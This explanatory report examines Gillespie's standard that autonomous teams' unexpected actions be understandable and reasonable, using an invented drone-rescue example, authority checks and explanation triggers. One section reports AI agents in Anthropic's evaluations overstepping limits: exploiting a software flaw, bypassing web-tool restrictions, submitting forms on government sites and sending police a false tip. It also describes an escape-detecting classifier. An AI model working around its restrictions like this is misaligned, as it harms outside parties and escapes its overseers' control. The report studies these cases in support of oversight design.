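# Explaining unexpected but reasonable actions by autonomous teams

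## What the requirement says and where it comes from

An autonomous human-machine team consists of at least one person and one or more machines, and software reassigns tasks among them as conditions change. The machines might be drones searching a flooded valley, the vehicles of a distribution network, or a single robot that looks after an elderly person at home. One person, the team leader, sets the team's goals and is accountable for its actions, but the software assigns the machines' tasks, often quickly. Sooner or later it will make an assignment the leader did not foresee, and the leader will have to decide whether to allow it.

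In 2022 Tony Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, proposed a standard for cases where an autonomous team does something its leader didn't expect. Gillespie wrote that trust in the team depends on whether its actions can be "understood and accepted as reasonable".

The last few words of the requirement are unusual. Gillespie starts with management research's definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that this party will perform a particular action. Under a strict reading of that definition, every unexpected action is a small breach of trust. The requirement replaces the expectation of a particular action with the condition that the leader can look at whatever the team did and find it sensible. This is a proposal, which Gillespie supports with arguments from engineering practice and law. Experiments would have to test whether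 people keep trusting a machine that surprises them and then gives a reason.

"Understood" is a weaker standard than it may seem. Gillespie grants that a leader may not easily follow why a learning algorithm produced a given decision. The leader does need to see the options the system compared well enough to judge its choice, and to understand them in time. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) work through an imaginary air traffic control assistant that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. They count a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time as a failure in its own right. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the recommendations or follow them blindly.

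### Responsibility and the leader's mental model

Gillespie argues, mostly on legal grounds, that a leader needs to understand the team even when it performs well. Legal authorities presume that some human is ultimately responsible for what an automated system does, but they have not agreed on which human. In a January 2022 report on automated vehicles, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland proposed that if a vehicle counts as autonomous, the organisations that supply and maintain its driving system are responsible, and otherwise the driver is. A team that keeps passing tasks between people and machines fits neither category neatly.

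Gillespie's most important requirement is therefore that an inquiry must be able to trace responsibility for every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder, in the organisation that uses the system or in one that supplies it. That person will often be the leader. A leader who let an action stand without knowing what it was based on cannot justify it afterwards, and may still be liable for it.

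This is rarely a problem with simple machinery. A person who directs a few deterministic machines does all the adapting and soon learns how each one responds to an instruction. That person's expectations come from a mental model, a set of beliefs about the situation and how the system works. Automatic reassignment weakens this model because the leader no longer picks the machine for each job. Machine learning may weaken it further by changing how the software picks machines or how a machine behaves on the job.

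*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on machine behaviour that people can interpret, lists several places where the mismatch can lie: the machine's beliefs about the current state of the world, its goals, its capabilities and the rewards it works towards. The survey also includes the observer's computing power. A person who can compare only a handful of plans may expect a worse plan than the machine finds, even if the two agree on every fact.

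### Two drones

This report uses an invented example from here on. A rescue team has two drones, A and B, and one casualty to reach. A coordinator, the software that assigns the team's tasks, has to send whichever drone will arrive sooner. The leader believes that A needs 3 minutes and B needs 5, and so expects A to go. The leader's mental model is missing three facts: a headwind slows A, a mast on A's route forces a detour, and smoke slows B.

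| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's estimate | 3 min | 5 min |
| Headwind | +3 min | none |
| Mast | +3 min | none |
| Smoke | none | +2 min |
| True time | 9 min | 7 min |

The coordinator sends B. The choice between drones falls within its authorised power, the range of actions it may take without asking the level above.

This is an unexpected but reasonable action, meaning one that the leader did not predict but would judge sensible given the relevant facts, and that is within the system's authority. The leader reasoned correctly. The leader and coordinator share a goal, and A is the right choice if the times are 3 and 5 minutes, as the leader believes. But at launch, the machine appears to the leader to be wasting two minutes of a casualty's time.

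The example also shows a problem with Gillespie's wording. In a second passage, Gillespie says that people can accept a learning algorithm's decision if it seems sensible and fits their mental model of the problem. Sending B does not fit the leader's model, and will fit only after somebody has corrected that model. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on planning for machines that work with people, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) say a designer can either make the machine conform to a person's expectations or have it change them by explaining. They also point out that a correct action may still need explaining. People are surprised when a toddler makes the best move on a chessboard, because the move does not match their model of the toddler.

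### Why not simply require the expected action?

Aviation has a long record of machines doing what their operators did not expect, and much of it is reason for caution. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA, use the term automation surprise for situations in which an automatic flight system takes an action, or fails to take one, and the crew did not expect it. Pilots describing such incidents asked "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" Before the surprise, there is already a gap between what the crew thinks the automation is set to do and what it is actually set to do. Crews generally noticed the gap when the aircraft flew through its target altitude without levelling off, not from their displays, and this sometimes left too little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the danger greatest when the automation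 acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the users' mental models have gaps, and feedback about present and future behaviour is weak. An autonomous team acts without immediate instruction by design, and no leader's model of it will be complete, so designers can do most about feedback. The problem persists. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, presents a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents in which changes in the automation's configuration could still be hidden from crews or poorly communicated to them.

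A leader hands over a goal partly because the machines have information, or can do calculations, that the leader lacks, so restricting the team to what its leader expects would defeat part of the purpose. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. Its programmers built a machine that played better than they did, so they could not predict each of its moves, but they still knew that its moves would tend towards winning.

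*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes more exactly what is lost by forbidding surprises. It models a person who gives orders and a robot that may or may not follow them. Obedience, *O*, is the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is the expected reward from the action the robot chooses, minus the reward from following the order. The difference is zero whenever the robot follows the order, so Δ can exceed zero only if *O* is less than one.

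That result concerns orders, but it extends to expectations if we assume that the leader would have ordered the action they expect. A team that never departs from expectation can then never do better than its leader would have done by giving the orders. In the drone example, the expected action gets help to the casualty in 9 minutes and the unexpected one takes 7, so a rule against surprises would lose two minutes in this case. The arithmetic is the same as in the model of Milli and colleagues, but the gain has a different source. In their model, the person knows what is worth wanting and the robot has to infer it, and the robot gains because people sometimes give poor orders. The drone coordinator gains because it has facts about wind, masts and smoke.

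*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) goes further and treats well-judged disobedience as an ability that designers should study and build. Mirsky argues that most cooperative systems follow instructions and conform to their users' expectations even when doing so is counterproductive or unsafe.

An unexpected action can still be the wrong one. Milli and colleagues also examined robots whose model of the person's preferences was wrong. A robot whose model omitted something the person cared about disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than one that just followed orders. For example, the leader might have been holding B back for a second casualty, which the coordinator's software had no way to represent. They conclude that, for now, designers should err on the side of obedience.

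Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player that picks its moves at random, using the same probabilities that an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer's predictions for the two are identical. Yet an improbable move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something the observer missed, while an improbable move from the random player is probably a bad one. The meaning of a surprising action therefore depends on what produced it, and a team leader often cannot tell. Woods repeats the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which act correctly for the world as they model it while the actual world is different. For example, drone B takes off in the same way whether there is a headwind on A's route or a broken wind sensor.

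The case against requiring expected behaviour seems sound, but dropping the requirement has a drawback. Pilots often discovered that something was wrong only because the aircraft did something unexpected. A leader who has learned to tolerate surprises loses part of that warning and needs another way to tell when something is wrong.

### Predictable, explainable, reasonable, accepted

Gillespie's requirement drops one property, predictability, and packs three others into a single phrase. People often run the four together.

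An action is predictable if the leader could have named it beforehand. It is explainable if somebody can give a true account of what led to it, in terms the leader can follow. It is reasonable if it is sensible given the relevant facts and within the system's authority, whether or not anyone has told the leader those facts. It is accepted if the leader decides to let it stand, which is warranted only if the action deserves it.

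Planning researchers call a plan explicable when it matches what an observer expects, which is nearly the reverse of what the ordinary word suggests. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that takes a roundabout route because its protruding arm might hit a wall. The detour is easy to explain, but it is inexplicable in their sense because an observer who doesn't know about the arm expects a straight line. They also distinguish explicable from predictable behaviour. If the leader thought both drones needed 4 minutes, sending either would match expectations, but the leader could not have predicted which would go. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) loosens the definition so that behaviour can count as explicable if the person entertains at least one model of the machine that would account for it. A leader who merely suspected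 a strong wind on A's route might then find the choice of B explicable.

Each of the four properties can be present without the other three.

Suppose a search drone has turned for home at the same ridge on each of its last ten flights, with most of its battery unused, and nobody can find the fault. Its operators can predict exactly where it will turn, but they can't explain why. The turn wastes the flight, and they override it every time.

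The loss of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 involved automated actions that were explainable but not reasonable. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, known as MCAS, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because its single sensor input wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The pilots, who did not know the software existed, fought it. Analysts could later explain the software's commands, but the explanation came too late for the crew and did not make the commands reasonable. The software was also using authority that its designers had given it, so staying within authority is not enough to make an action reasonable.

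An action can be reasonable without being expected or explainable. Suppose a weak chess player is allowed to consult a strong program, and it suggests a quiet rook move that the player did not foresee. The case for the move consists of millions of positions, and neither the program's display nor anyone in the room can reduce them to a reason the player could follow. The move is the best on the board, but the player rejects it and loses.

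Acceptance on its own is the most worrying case, because it looks like success to anyone who counts only how often leaders let actions stand. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a system's cues without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the cues anyway. For example, the coordinator might send B towards a street that the leader can see on camera is on fire. The leader expected A, and the log records no reason for choosing B, but the leader lets B go. Trust can produce this result as easily as inattention can. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that people ask for fewer explanations from those they trust, even when they find the behaviour puzzling.

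## Setting limits on what counts as a reasonable action

A leader can judge only the actions they notice, and in a busy team they will miss many. Gillespie therefore wants the design to rule out unreasonable actions in advance. Each part of the team has its own authorised power, and Gillespie's definition of the term ends with "no other actions being allowed". Any action outside the permitted range is forbidden, even if nobody thought to prohibit it.

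Gillespie adds these limits to an existing design for the control software of unmanned military vehicles. Albus, Huang and colleagues set out the design in *4D/RCS* (2002), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It copies an army's chain of command. Every unit, from a single motor to a battalion, is a node that takes orders from the node above and gives orders to those below. A person or a machine can fill a node. Each level plans over a different period. The node in charge of one vehicle plans a minute ahead and replans every five seconds, while the node coordinating several vehicles plans about ten minutes ahead and replans about once a minute.

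Albus and colleagues define an appropriate action as the one that maximises the probability of achieving the mission's goals. By that definition, a rescue drone should cross a hospital's helicopter approach if doing so makes the rescue more likely to succeed. Their design provides for rules of engagement, but the definition leaves out effects on people outside the mission. Designers can use authorised power to include those other considerations.

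### Five levels

Gillespie's version for a human-machine team has five levels.

| Level | Role | In the drone team |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Team leader | Sets goals, priorities and success criteria | The rescue leader |
| 2. Interface | Translates goals into instructions, monitors the leader's workload, presents unresolved problems | The control station |
| 3. Dynamic task manager | Divides the work and assigns resources | The coordinator |
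| 4. Task managers | Run individual tasks with the resources assigned to them | The software managing this casualty's rescue |
| 5. Resources | Do the work | Drones A and B |

Information from any level can reach the leader, but instructions go down one level at a time. This is stricter than the 2002 design, in which any function of any node may have an operator interface that lets a person override it. Gillespie's leader can look at a drone's data but has to change the drone's orders through the levels in between, which work out the consequences and report back. This takes longer, but it preserves the trail of authorisation that an inquiry would need.

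Gillespie leaves designers to decide whether task managers at level 4 may trade resources among themselves. Trading would reduce the coordinator's work, but the coordinator might then plan to use a drone that a manager has already traded to another task.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the coordinator has two plans besides the obvious ones. Drone B could save a minute by crossing the hospital's helicopter approach, which the coordinator is not authorised to order. Drone A could avoid both the mast and the headwind by taking a long detour.

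The coordinator receives its task and success criteria from level 2 and checks that the task is within its authority. It then generates plans and predicts the consequences of each using its world model, its internal representation of the situation. Gillespie calls the number of predictions *N* and the number of plans that go forward for ranking *M*, where *M* ≤ *N*. Here *N* is four, but the detour needs more battery than A has, so *M* is three. The coordinator ranks those three by arrival time and checks the best one against its authorised power. If that plan fails this check, the coordinator tries the next.

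| Plan | Predicted arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B across the helicopter approach | 6 min | Ranked first, fails the authority check |
| B by its usual route | 7 min | Ranked second, passes, B takes off |
| A by its usual route | 9 min | Ranked third, not checked |
| A by the long detour | none | Dropped before ranking |

If all three had failed, the coordinator would have put its part of the team into a safe mode and informed level 2. The node above would then reconsider its own options and, if it had none, pass the problem up to the leader. A higher node can also temporarily relax a lower node's limits if its own predictions allow.

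In this cycle the leader never hears about the 6-minute plan, because the coordinator found a permitted alternative. Yet the leader might have been able to clear the airspace with one phone call. Elsewhere Gillespie describes a different rule, under which an action that would exceed a limit first goes to the leader with its justification. The rules conflict here, so a designer has to choose between them. Saving ten minutes would justify interrupting the leader, though saving one might not. Gillespie suggests triggers for the leader to enquire before certain defined types of critical action, and a trigger could cover forbidden plans that are much better than the permitted ones.

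Safe modes need the same kind of thought. Stopping is usually safe for a motor, but if a rescue team's safe mode grounds both drones, the casualty is left waiting for help.

### Refused medication

Gillespie's clearest example of a limit is a robot that looks after an elderly person at home. A health care provider leases out and maintains the robot, but the elderly person leads the team. The robot offers an approved medicine and the person refuses it, which is their legal right. Forcing them to take it would be assault. Level 2 instructs the lower level to offer the medicine again in five minutes. Several refusals could trigger an alert, because a human outside the team now needs to make a medical judgement. Gillespie treats this alert as the robot's fail-safe mode.

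If the robot judged plans only by how likely the person was to take the medicine, hiding the tablet in their food might look like a good plan. Limiting the robot to offering, waiting and alerting rules out that plan, even if no designer thought of it.

The usual referral route doesn't work here because the person at the top of the chain is the one refusing. The alert has to go to someone outside the team, which may surprise a leader who thought the matter was closed. It also discloses something about the leader's health, so the designers have to decide who may receive it.

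They also have to decide how many refusals count as "several". The right number depends on the medicine, because a vitamin can wait until tomorrow but insulin may not be able to. The number has to come from people who know about medicine and patients' rights, because engineers can't find it by testing the robot.

### Who turns "reasonable" into limits?

Gillespie accepts that "reasonable" is a social and legal term and that engineers can't define it alone. At the lower levels, they can mostly set technical bounds, such as a minimum distance from people or a rule against interfering with higher-priority tasks. At higher levels, setting limits involves interpreting laws and weighing effects on outsiders. Gillespie expects lawyers, social scientists and engineers to need several rounds of work before they can express these as fixed limits. Responsibility for safety then falls to whoever specifies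 what a node must refer upwards.

Setting limits on what counts as a reasonable action is much harder in a flooded valley than in a bounded setting such as an airport or a distribution network, where designers can define the possible actions and measure progress.

Limits on each node may also fail to cover what the nodes do together. Gillespie treats the sum of the nodes' limits as a limit on the whole team. Nodes at the same level share a database, compare their plans and refer any conflict they cannot resolve to the level above. This should work when two tasks need the same drone, but it would not detect a combined effect that the database does not represent, such as the noise of six separately permitted flights drowning out a casualty's shouts.

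### Why machine learning stays out of the final check

Gillespie does not allow machine learning to decide whether a chosen plan is within a node's authority, but allows it almost everywhere else in the node. A learning algorithm can interpret sensor data, predict consequences, help with ranking, or propose its own plan to compete with the others.

An algorithm that learns will always produce some answer, however bad, and its behaviour may change over time. Engineers can test a fixed check in advance, so the leader and any regulator know that a strange proposal still has to pass the same limits as an ordinary one. Gillespie's one concession is to allow the check to include tools that engineers developed with AI, provided that thorough testing shows the tools are deterministic and do not evolve after installation. This concession may be larger than it looks, because even though a neural network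 that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, its designers still can't list the inputs for which the answer is wrong.

A fixed check also depends on the accuracy of the predictions it receives. Suppose the coordinator may send a drone only if it will return with at least 20% of its battery. A learned model predicts 25%, so the check approves the flight, but the drone runs out of power over the water. The check worked as designed, but it can only block actions whose predicted consequences break the limit.

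### The cost of asking the leader

When forecasts are uncertain, the system could refer more decisions to the leader. Gillespie warns that the false alarm rate must be low for the leader to keep trusting the system, but gives no figure for an acceptable rate.

Even a trigger that is right about 95% of routine assignments can send the leader mostly unnecessary referrals. Suppose the coordinator makes 200 assignments in a shift, and two of them need the leader. A trigger that catches both but also flags 5% of the other 198 sends the leader about twelve referrals, of which about ten are unnecessary. A leader who has learned that most referrals are pointless may approve the important ones without reading them.

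Gillespie thinks deciding when to refer a problem to the leader will require AI analysis of mostly uncertain data. If so, machine learning will influence which problems the leader hears about, even if it has no part in the final check.

Gillespie also suggests that a leader who distrusts a node can change its authorised power so that more of its questionable actions are referred to a human. This is sensible for one faulty node, but if pointless referrals caused the distrust, more referrals will increase it.

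### When the two standards disagree

Gillespie uses "reasonable" in two ways. For the leader, a decision is reasonable if it makes sense in their mental model. For a node, checking an action against authorised power substitutes for judging whether its consequences are reasonable. An action can meet either standard and fail the other.

The coordinator has the authority to send B by its usual route, but doing so does not fit the leader's uncorrected model. Passing the authority check does not show that B was the better choice, because a plan to send A would also have passed, even though A would have arrived two minutes later.

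The flight across the helicopter approach is the opposite case. A leader who has the right flight times but does not know about the restriction would see that plan as the obvious choice and approve of it, but the coordinator has no authority to carry it out. An explanation that mentioned only the minute saved would be true, but it would make the leader more confident in a plan that the coordinator should have rejected. Even if the coordinator refers the plan upwards, the leader may not be able to authorise it, because Gillespie requires human authorisations to comply with the law too.

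An unexpected action therefore has to meet both standards, after any errors in the leader's model are corrected. The authority check has to come first because, unlike the leader's judgement, it can be applied before every action.

### Agents that worked around their restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives recent examples of software continuing after it reaches a limit. It describes what the company's Claude models did on outside websites and systems, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The models submitted sensitive forms on real sites, exploited a software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency involved.

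Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most of this behaviour was what Anthropic calls persistence. When a model could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. In Gillespie's cycle, a node that cannot finish its task as given tries another permitted plan. If there is none, it goes into a safe mode and refers the problem upwards.

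One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms, The Business Times reported in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A list of prohibitions leaves gaps like this, whereas a list of permitted actions would have let the model submit the form only if somebody had included that action.

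According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. But the company also says that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, so it relies on several layers of protection. Such ambiguity is a fair objection to treating authorised power as a complete solution. Designers can probably list what a drone coordinator may do, but a list for an agent on the open web would either leave out much of its useful work or contain entries as broad as "submit forms".

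Clear instructions did not always help either. Search Engine Journal describes a test in which a model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it wrongly predicted that another confirmation page would follow, a forecasting error like the one about the drone's battery.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard that resembles Gillespie's final check. A classifier looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Classifiers usually rely on machine learning, however, so this one probably does a job that Gillespie would reserve for fixed rules. When Anthropic tried its newer protective measures on the cases in the October report, they blocked every one. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker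 evidence about cases nobody has seen yet.

These actions are easy to explain. The model had a task, something was in the way, and a workaround got the task done. A sympathetic leader might find that account persuasive, but it would not make the action reasonable, and it might not be true. Anthropic cautioned that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from its own explanations alone, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). Explaining an action also does not undo it once the model has submitted a form. Anthropic responded with a much blunter limit, switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour.

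## Deciding when an action needs explaining

An action can pass every authority check and still baffle the leader. A coordinator that makes 200 assignments in a shift can't usefully explain them all, so designers have to decide which ones it should explain. They also have to decide whether the software should wait for a question or give a proactive explanation, which comes without being asked for and usually before the surprising action.

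People seem to want reasons in most situations other than routine success. The preregistered study *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) showed 186 participants videos of robots in seven kinds of situation, including errors and tasks the robot could not do, and asked them to rate ways for the robot to respond. Giving a reason was one of the two top-rated responses in every situation except when the robot had behaved normally and succeeded. People ask human teammates for reasons too. *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action* (Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues, 2024) classified messages between people working on a simulated emergency, and found that most explanation-related messages asked about a decision or action.

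Sending drone B counts as a routine success in the coordinator's data but looks like an error to the leader, so software that explained only its own failures would not explain it.

### Seven triggers

In *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) concluded that surprise should be a primary motivation for explaining an agent's actions. They drew on their experience building autonomous agents at the research institute SRI International. When an agent suddenly turned away from its destination, they would assume a fault, then investigate and find that it had a good reason, such as a more urgent task.

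They sort explanations by purpose. Some inform by answering plain questions, such as where a drone is going, and are most useful while a person is getting to know the system. Others reconcile by addressing a violated expectation. A third group, which they call "prime", prepares a person to help. For example, an agent with little confidence in its best action can tell its supervisor why it needs help and let them confirm or override the choice. In Gillespie's design, a node that refers a problem upwards would need to give this third kind of explanation.

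Gervasio and colleagues concentrate on reconciling. They assume that people and agents share objectives, and list what anyone would expect of a sensible teammate, so they don't need a full model of what the person expects. Software can then look for departures from each expectation. They list seven triggers but do not regard the list as exhaustive. The last column of the table below applies the triggers to the drones.

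| Trigger | Expectation violated | What the explanation must say | Does sending B set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical deviation | The agent will act as it has in similar situations | That the action is unusual, and why | Only if A normally flies such rescues |
| Unusual situation | Operations will be normal | What is unusual about the situation | Only if such winds are rare |
| Human knowledge limitation | The agent has the same information as the person | The criteria for the decision | Yes, the leader lacks three facts |
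| Preference violation | The agent will keep to stated preferences | Which preference it is breaking, and why | Only if the leader asked to keep B in reserve |
| Indistinguishable effects | The agent will do the obvious thing | That other options are about as good | No, the true times differ by two minutes |
| Plan deviation | The agent will follow the plan | The new plan and the reason for it | Only if A already had the task |
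| Indirect trajectory | The agent will move towards its goal | The goal and the reason for the detour | No, but sending A would, because of the mast |

Some of these are fairly easy to detect. Logs show what an agent did in similar situations, and a drone's heading shows whether it is still flying towards its last target.

The knowledge trigger is harder, because the coordinator needs some idea of what the leader doesn't know. Gervasio and colleagues were also working on a controller that flagged assignments to suboptimal resources, and how readily it explained an assignment depended on how suboptimal the resource was. For the drones, the result depends on which flight times the software uses. With the true times, B is the better drone and there is nothing to flag, but with the times for clear air and an open route, B looks two minutes worse. The coordinator could therefore plan twice, once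 with live data and once with standard conditions, and explain its choice when the two plans differ by more than, say, a minute. This would catch the present case without a model of this particular leader, but it would miss expectations based on something only the leader knows, such as a plan to keep B for a second casualty.

In the paper's sample message for a violated preference, a drone announces "Entering no-fly zone to avoid dangerously high winds." This explanation is adequate only if avoiding the zone is a preference and not one of the drone's limits.

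The evidence for proactive explanation in this paper is slight. Gervasio and colleagues ran a user study with four participants, who looked at snapshots of an imaginary firefighting and rescue operation by drones. In the baseline condition, participants could see the drones' assignments and ask basic questions, and in the other they also received pop-up explanations of certain decisions in advance. All four found the pop-ups useful, one of them particularly for "anything that was counterintuitive or represented a big change". This is encouraging, but the study can't show which of the seven triggers are worth an interruption. The participants' questions may be more informative, since everyone wanted to know the overall plan and the drones' priorities. A short briefing on priorities at the start of a shift might prevent many surprises.

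### How surprise affects the demand for reasons

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, measured the link between surprise and wanting an explanation. Thirty-three students, researchers and faculty members saw a picture of a robot in a kitchen and read three to six short scenarios in which it did something unlikely. In the paper's running example, a user asks the robot to load the used cups on the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first without the cups. The dishwasher door is shut, and the robot needs a free hand to open it. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six possible explanations.

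Surprise is a good trigger for giving an explanation. Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% interval 1.93 to 5.62). If people at one level of surprise are evenly split on wanting an explanation, about 77% of people one point higher would want one. But the fitted equation also implies that about 42% of people who were not surprised at all would want one, assuming the equation used the surprise scale as printed.

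The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis appears to treat the responses as independent although each participant gave several. The participants also read about a robot at their leisure, and a leader during a rescue may want fewer explanations.

The usefulness ratings varied widely with content. The drone messages in this table are invented equivalents.

| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) | Drone equivalent |
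|---|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 | "A has a headwind and a mast in its way" |
| Key factors plus a redundant action | 4.06 | The same, plus "B will climb after take-off" |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 | Every wind, smoke and battery reading |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 | Every task the coordinator has planned |
| The goal alone | 1.59 | "To reach the casualty" |
| The action alone | 1.53 | "Launching B" |

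It makes sense that the goal scored low, because the leader already knows that the aim is to reach the casualty, and that aim would equally justify sending A. Many status displays show little more than the action and the goal, the two kinds of content these participants found least useful.

### An algorithm that learns what to expect

Wang and colleagues also propose an algorithm for deciding which actions to explain, designed for robots whose software stores goals, beliefs about the world, and the plans it has committed to. For each action *a*, the software keeps a set *N*(*a*) of the actions that the user expects to come next. When the robot adopts a plan, the software checks each pair of consecutive actions. If the later action is not in the earlier one's set, the software marks the later action for explanation and adds it to that set, so the pair counts as expected from then on.

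A robot that starts with empty sets explains every pair once. Designers can avoid this by filling in common pairs, such as opening a door and going through it. They can also keep separate sets for each user.

Another algorithm composes the explanation by collecting the conditions that led to the current plan and any larger plan containing it, then finding the next planned action that will change one of those conditions. For the dishwasher, the explanation is roughly that the robot is going to the dishwasher to open it because the cup is used, the door is closed and the robot's hand is free. The worked example is a better guide for implementation than the formal definition, which, taken literally, leaves out the current plan's own conditions, including the closed door.

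The algorithm for choosing actions has a similar error. Its loop, as printed, tests only the later action of each pair, so it never tests the first action of a plan. The surprising plan is to go to the dishwasher and then open it, so the algorithm might explain why the robot opens the dishwasher but not why it went there. A simple fix is for the software to compare a plan's first action with the last action of the previous plan.

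The lack of context is more serious. Suppose the coordinator once launched B after locating a casualty and explained that A had a headwind. The next day is calm, and the coordinator launches B because A has a failing motor. The leader has good reason to be surprised, but gets no explanation because "locate casualty, launch B" is already in the set. The same would happen if a broken wind sensor caused the choice. Storing the conditions with each pair would help, but if they are too detailed, every situation is new and the robot explains everything.

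The algorithm also adds a pair to the set when it marks the action, before the robot has explained anything. It therefore counts the pair as familiar even if the robot then drops the plan or the user is out of the room. It also cannot detect an omission, such as A staying on the ground when the leader expected it to fly.

Wang and colleagues built a prototype for a simulated household robot, using a predefined list of expected behaviours instead of the learned sets. They have not yet tested the prototype's explanations on people.

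### Predicting what the operator would have done

Software can try to simulate how a person plans instead of recording what that person has seen. Reitter, Xu and colleagues do this in *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators* using ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. Their model predicts the route an operator would choose for a robot, and the system gives an explanation when the robot's route differs.

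A standard route planner searches for the shortest workable path. The cognitive model works more like a person with a map, taking from each position the available straight line that most reduces the distance to the goal and backtracking if it gets stuck. In earlier work the researchers compared its routes with routes that operators had set for teams of 4, 8 or 12 simulated rescue robots. A model like this might predict that a drone leader picks whichever drone looks nearer on the map, without estimating flight times. In that case the standard-conditions calculation above would sometimes be wrong about which actions surprise the leader.

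Reitter and colleagues planned to compare explanations triggered by the model with continuous explanations, explanations on request, and no explanations. They had not finished the experiment when they described it, so the paper gives no evidence that operators are surprised when the model predicts they will be. They point out that the operator may be better informed, for instance when a person interprets a video feed more accurately than computer vision can. They planned a further experiment with a robot that steers around harmless broken glass and drives into water, which it should avoid. A surprise detector would flag both routes if the operator expected otherwise, but it would not identify whether the robot or the operator was wrong.

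A deviation may also be too small to mention. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), the robot compares its plan with a model of what the user expects and communicates the fewest actions that bring the difference below a threshold. Even a large deviation may not surprise someone who can explain it. *Predicting Surprise Judgments from Explanation Graphs* describes a cognitive model in which events are less surprising when they are easy to explain. If the leader can see trees bending in the wind along A's route, the choice of B may not need explaining.

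Software could also detect confusion directly by tracking the leader's eyes. *Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking* reports that gaze patterns during a virtual cooking task differed depending on whether the user was confused, the agent had made an error, or the two were working together successfully. The best classifier used samples of three to five seconds. This approach needs no model of the leader's beliefs, but it detects confusion only after it has begun, and only if the leader is looking at the relevant part of the display.

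### Expectations that change as the leader watches

Each action the leader sees changes what they expect next. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, give the example of a supervisor watching a robot retrieve valuables from a burning building. The supervisor at first expects the robot to take the shortest route. After it avoids one corridor near the fire, the supervisor can guess that it is sensitive to heat, so its next detour no longer seems strange.

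Their method assigns a probability to each model of the robot that the person might hold. After every action, it raises the probability of the models that would have produced that action. To test whether people's beliefs change in this way, they showed 60 participants a taxi's schedule, one pick-up at a time. Distant guests paid more. The researchers told participants that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but traffic was actually heavy. One group saw the taxi collect a distant guest and then three nearby ones, and came to believe that traffic was heavy. Another group saw it collect only distant guests, as people would expect in light traffic, and wrongly believed that traffic was light. A third group, whose taxi alternated between distant and nearby guests, gave mixed answers.

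A simplified version of the calculation, with invented probabilities, shows what the leader might conclude from seeing B take off without an explanation.

| Possibility | Leader's belief before launch | Chance of B being sent if true | Leader's belief after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator working, nothing slowing A | 80% | 5% | 22% |
| Coordinator working, something slowing A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
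| Coordinator faulty | 10% | 50% | 28% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, divided by 18%, the overall chance that B goes. The leader now correctly thinks it fairly likely that something is slowing A, but the leader's suspicion of a fault has also nearly tripled. Hanni and Zhang assume that the robot is rational, so their model leaves out the possibility of a faulty coordinator. A real leader probably does consider it, and an explanation that names a headwind the leader can check would help to rule it out.

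Changing expectations also affect when the next explanation is needed. After an hour of headwind and several launches of B, the leader will expect B. If the wind then drops and the coordinator goes back to A, it will need to explain A, even though it didn't need to before.

### Before or after the action

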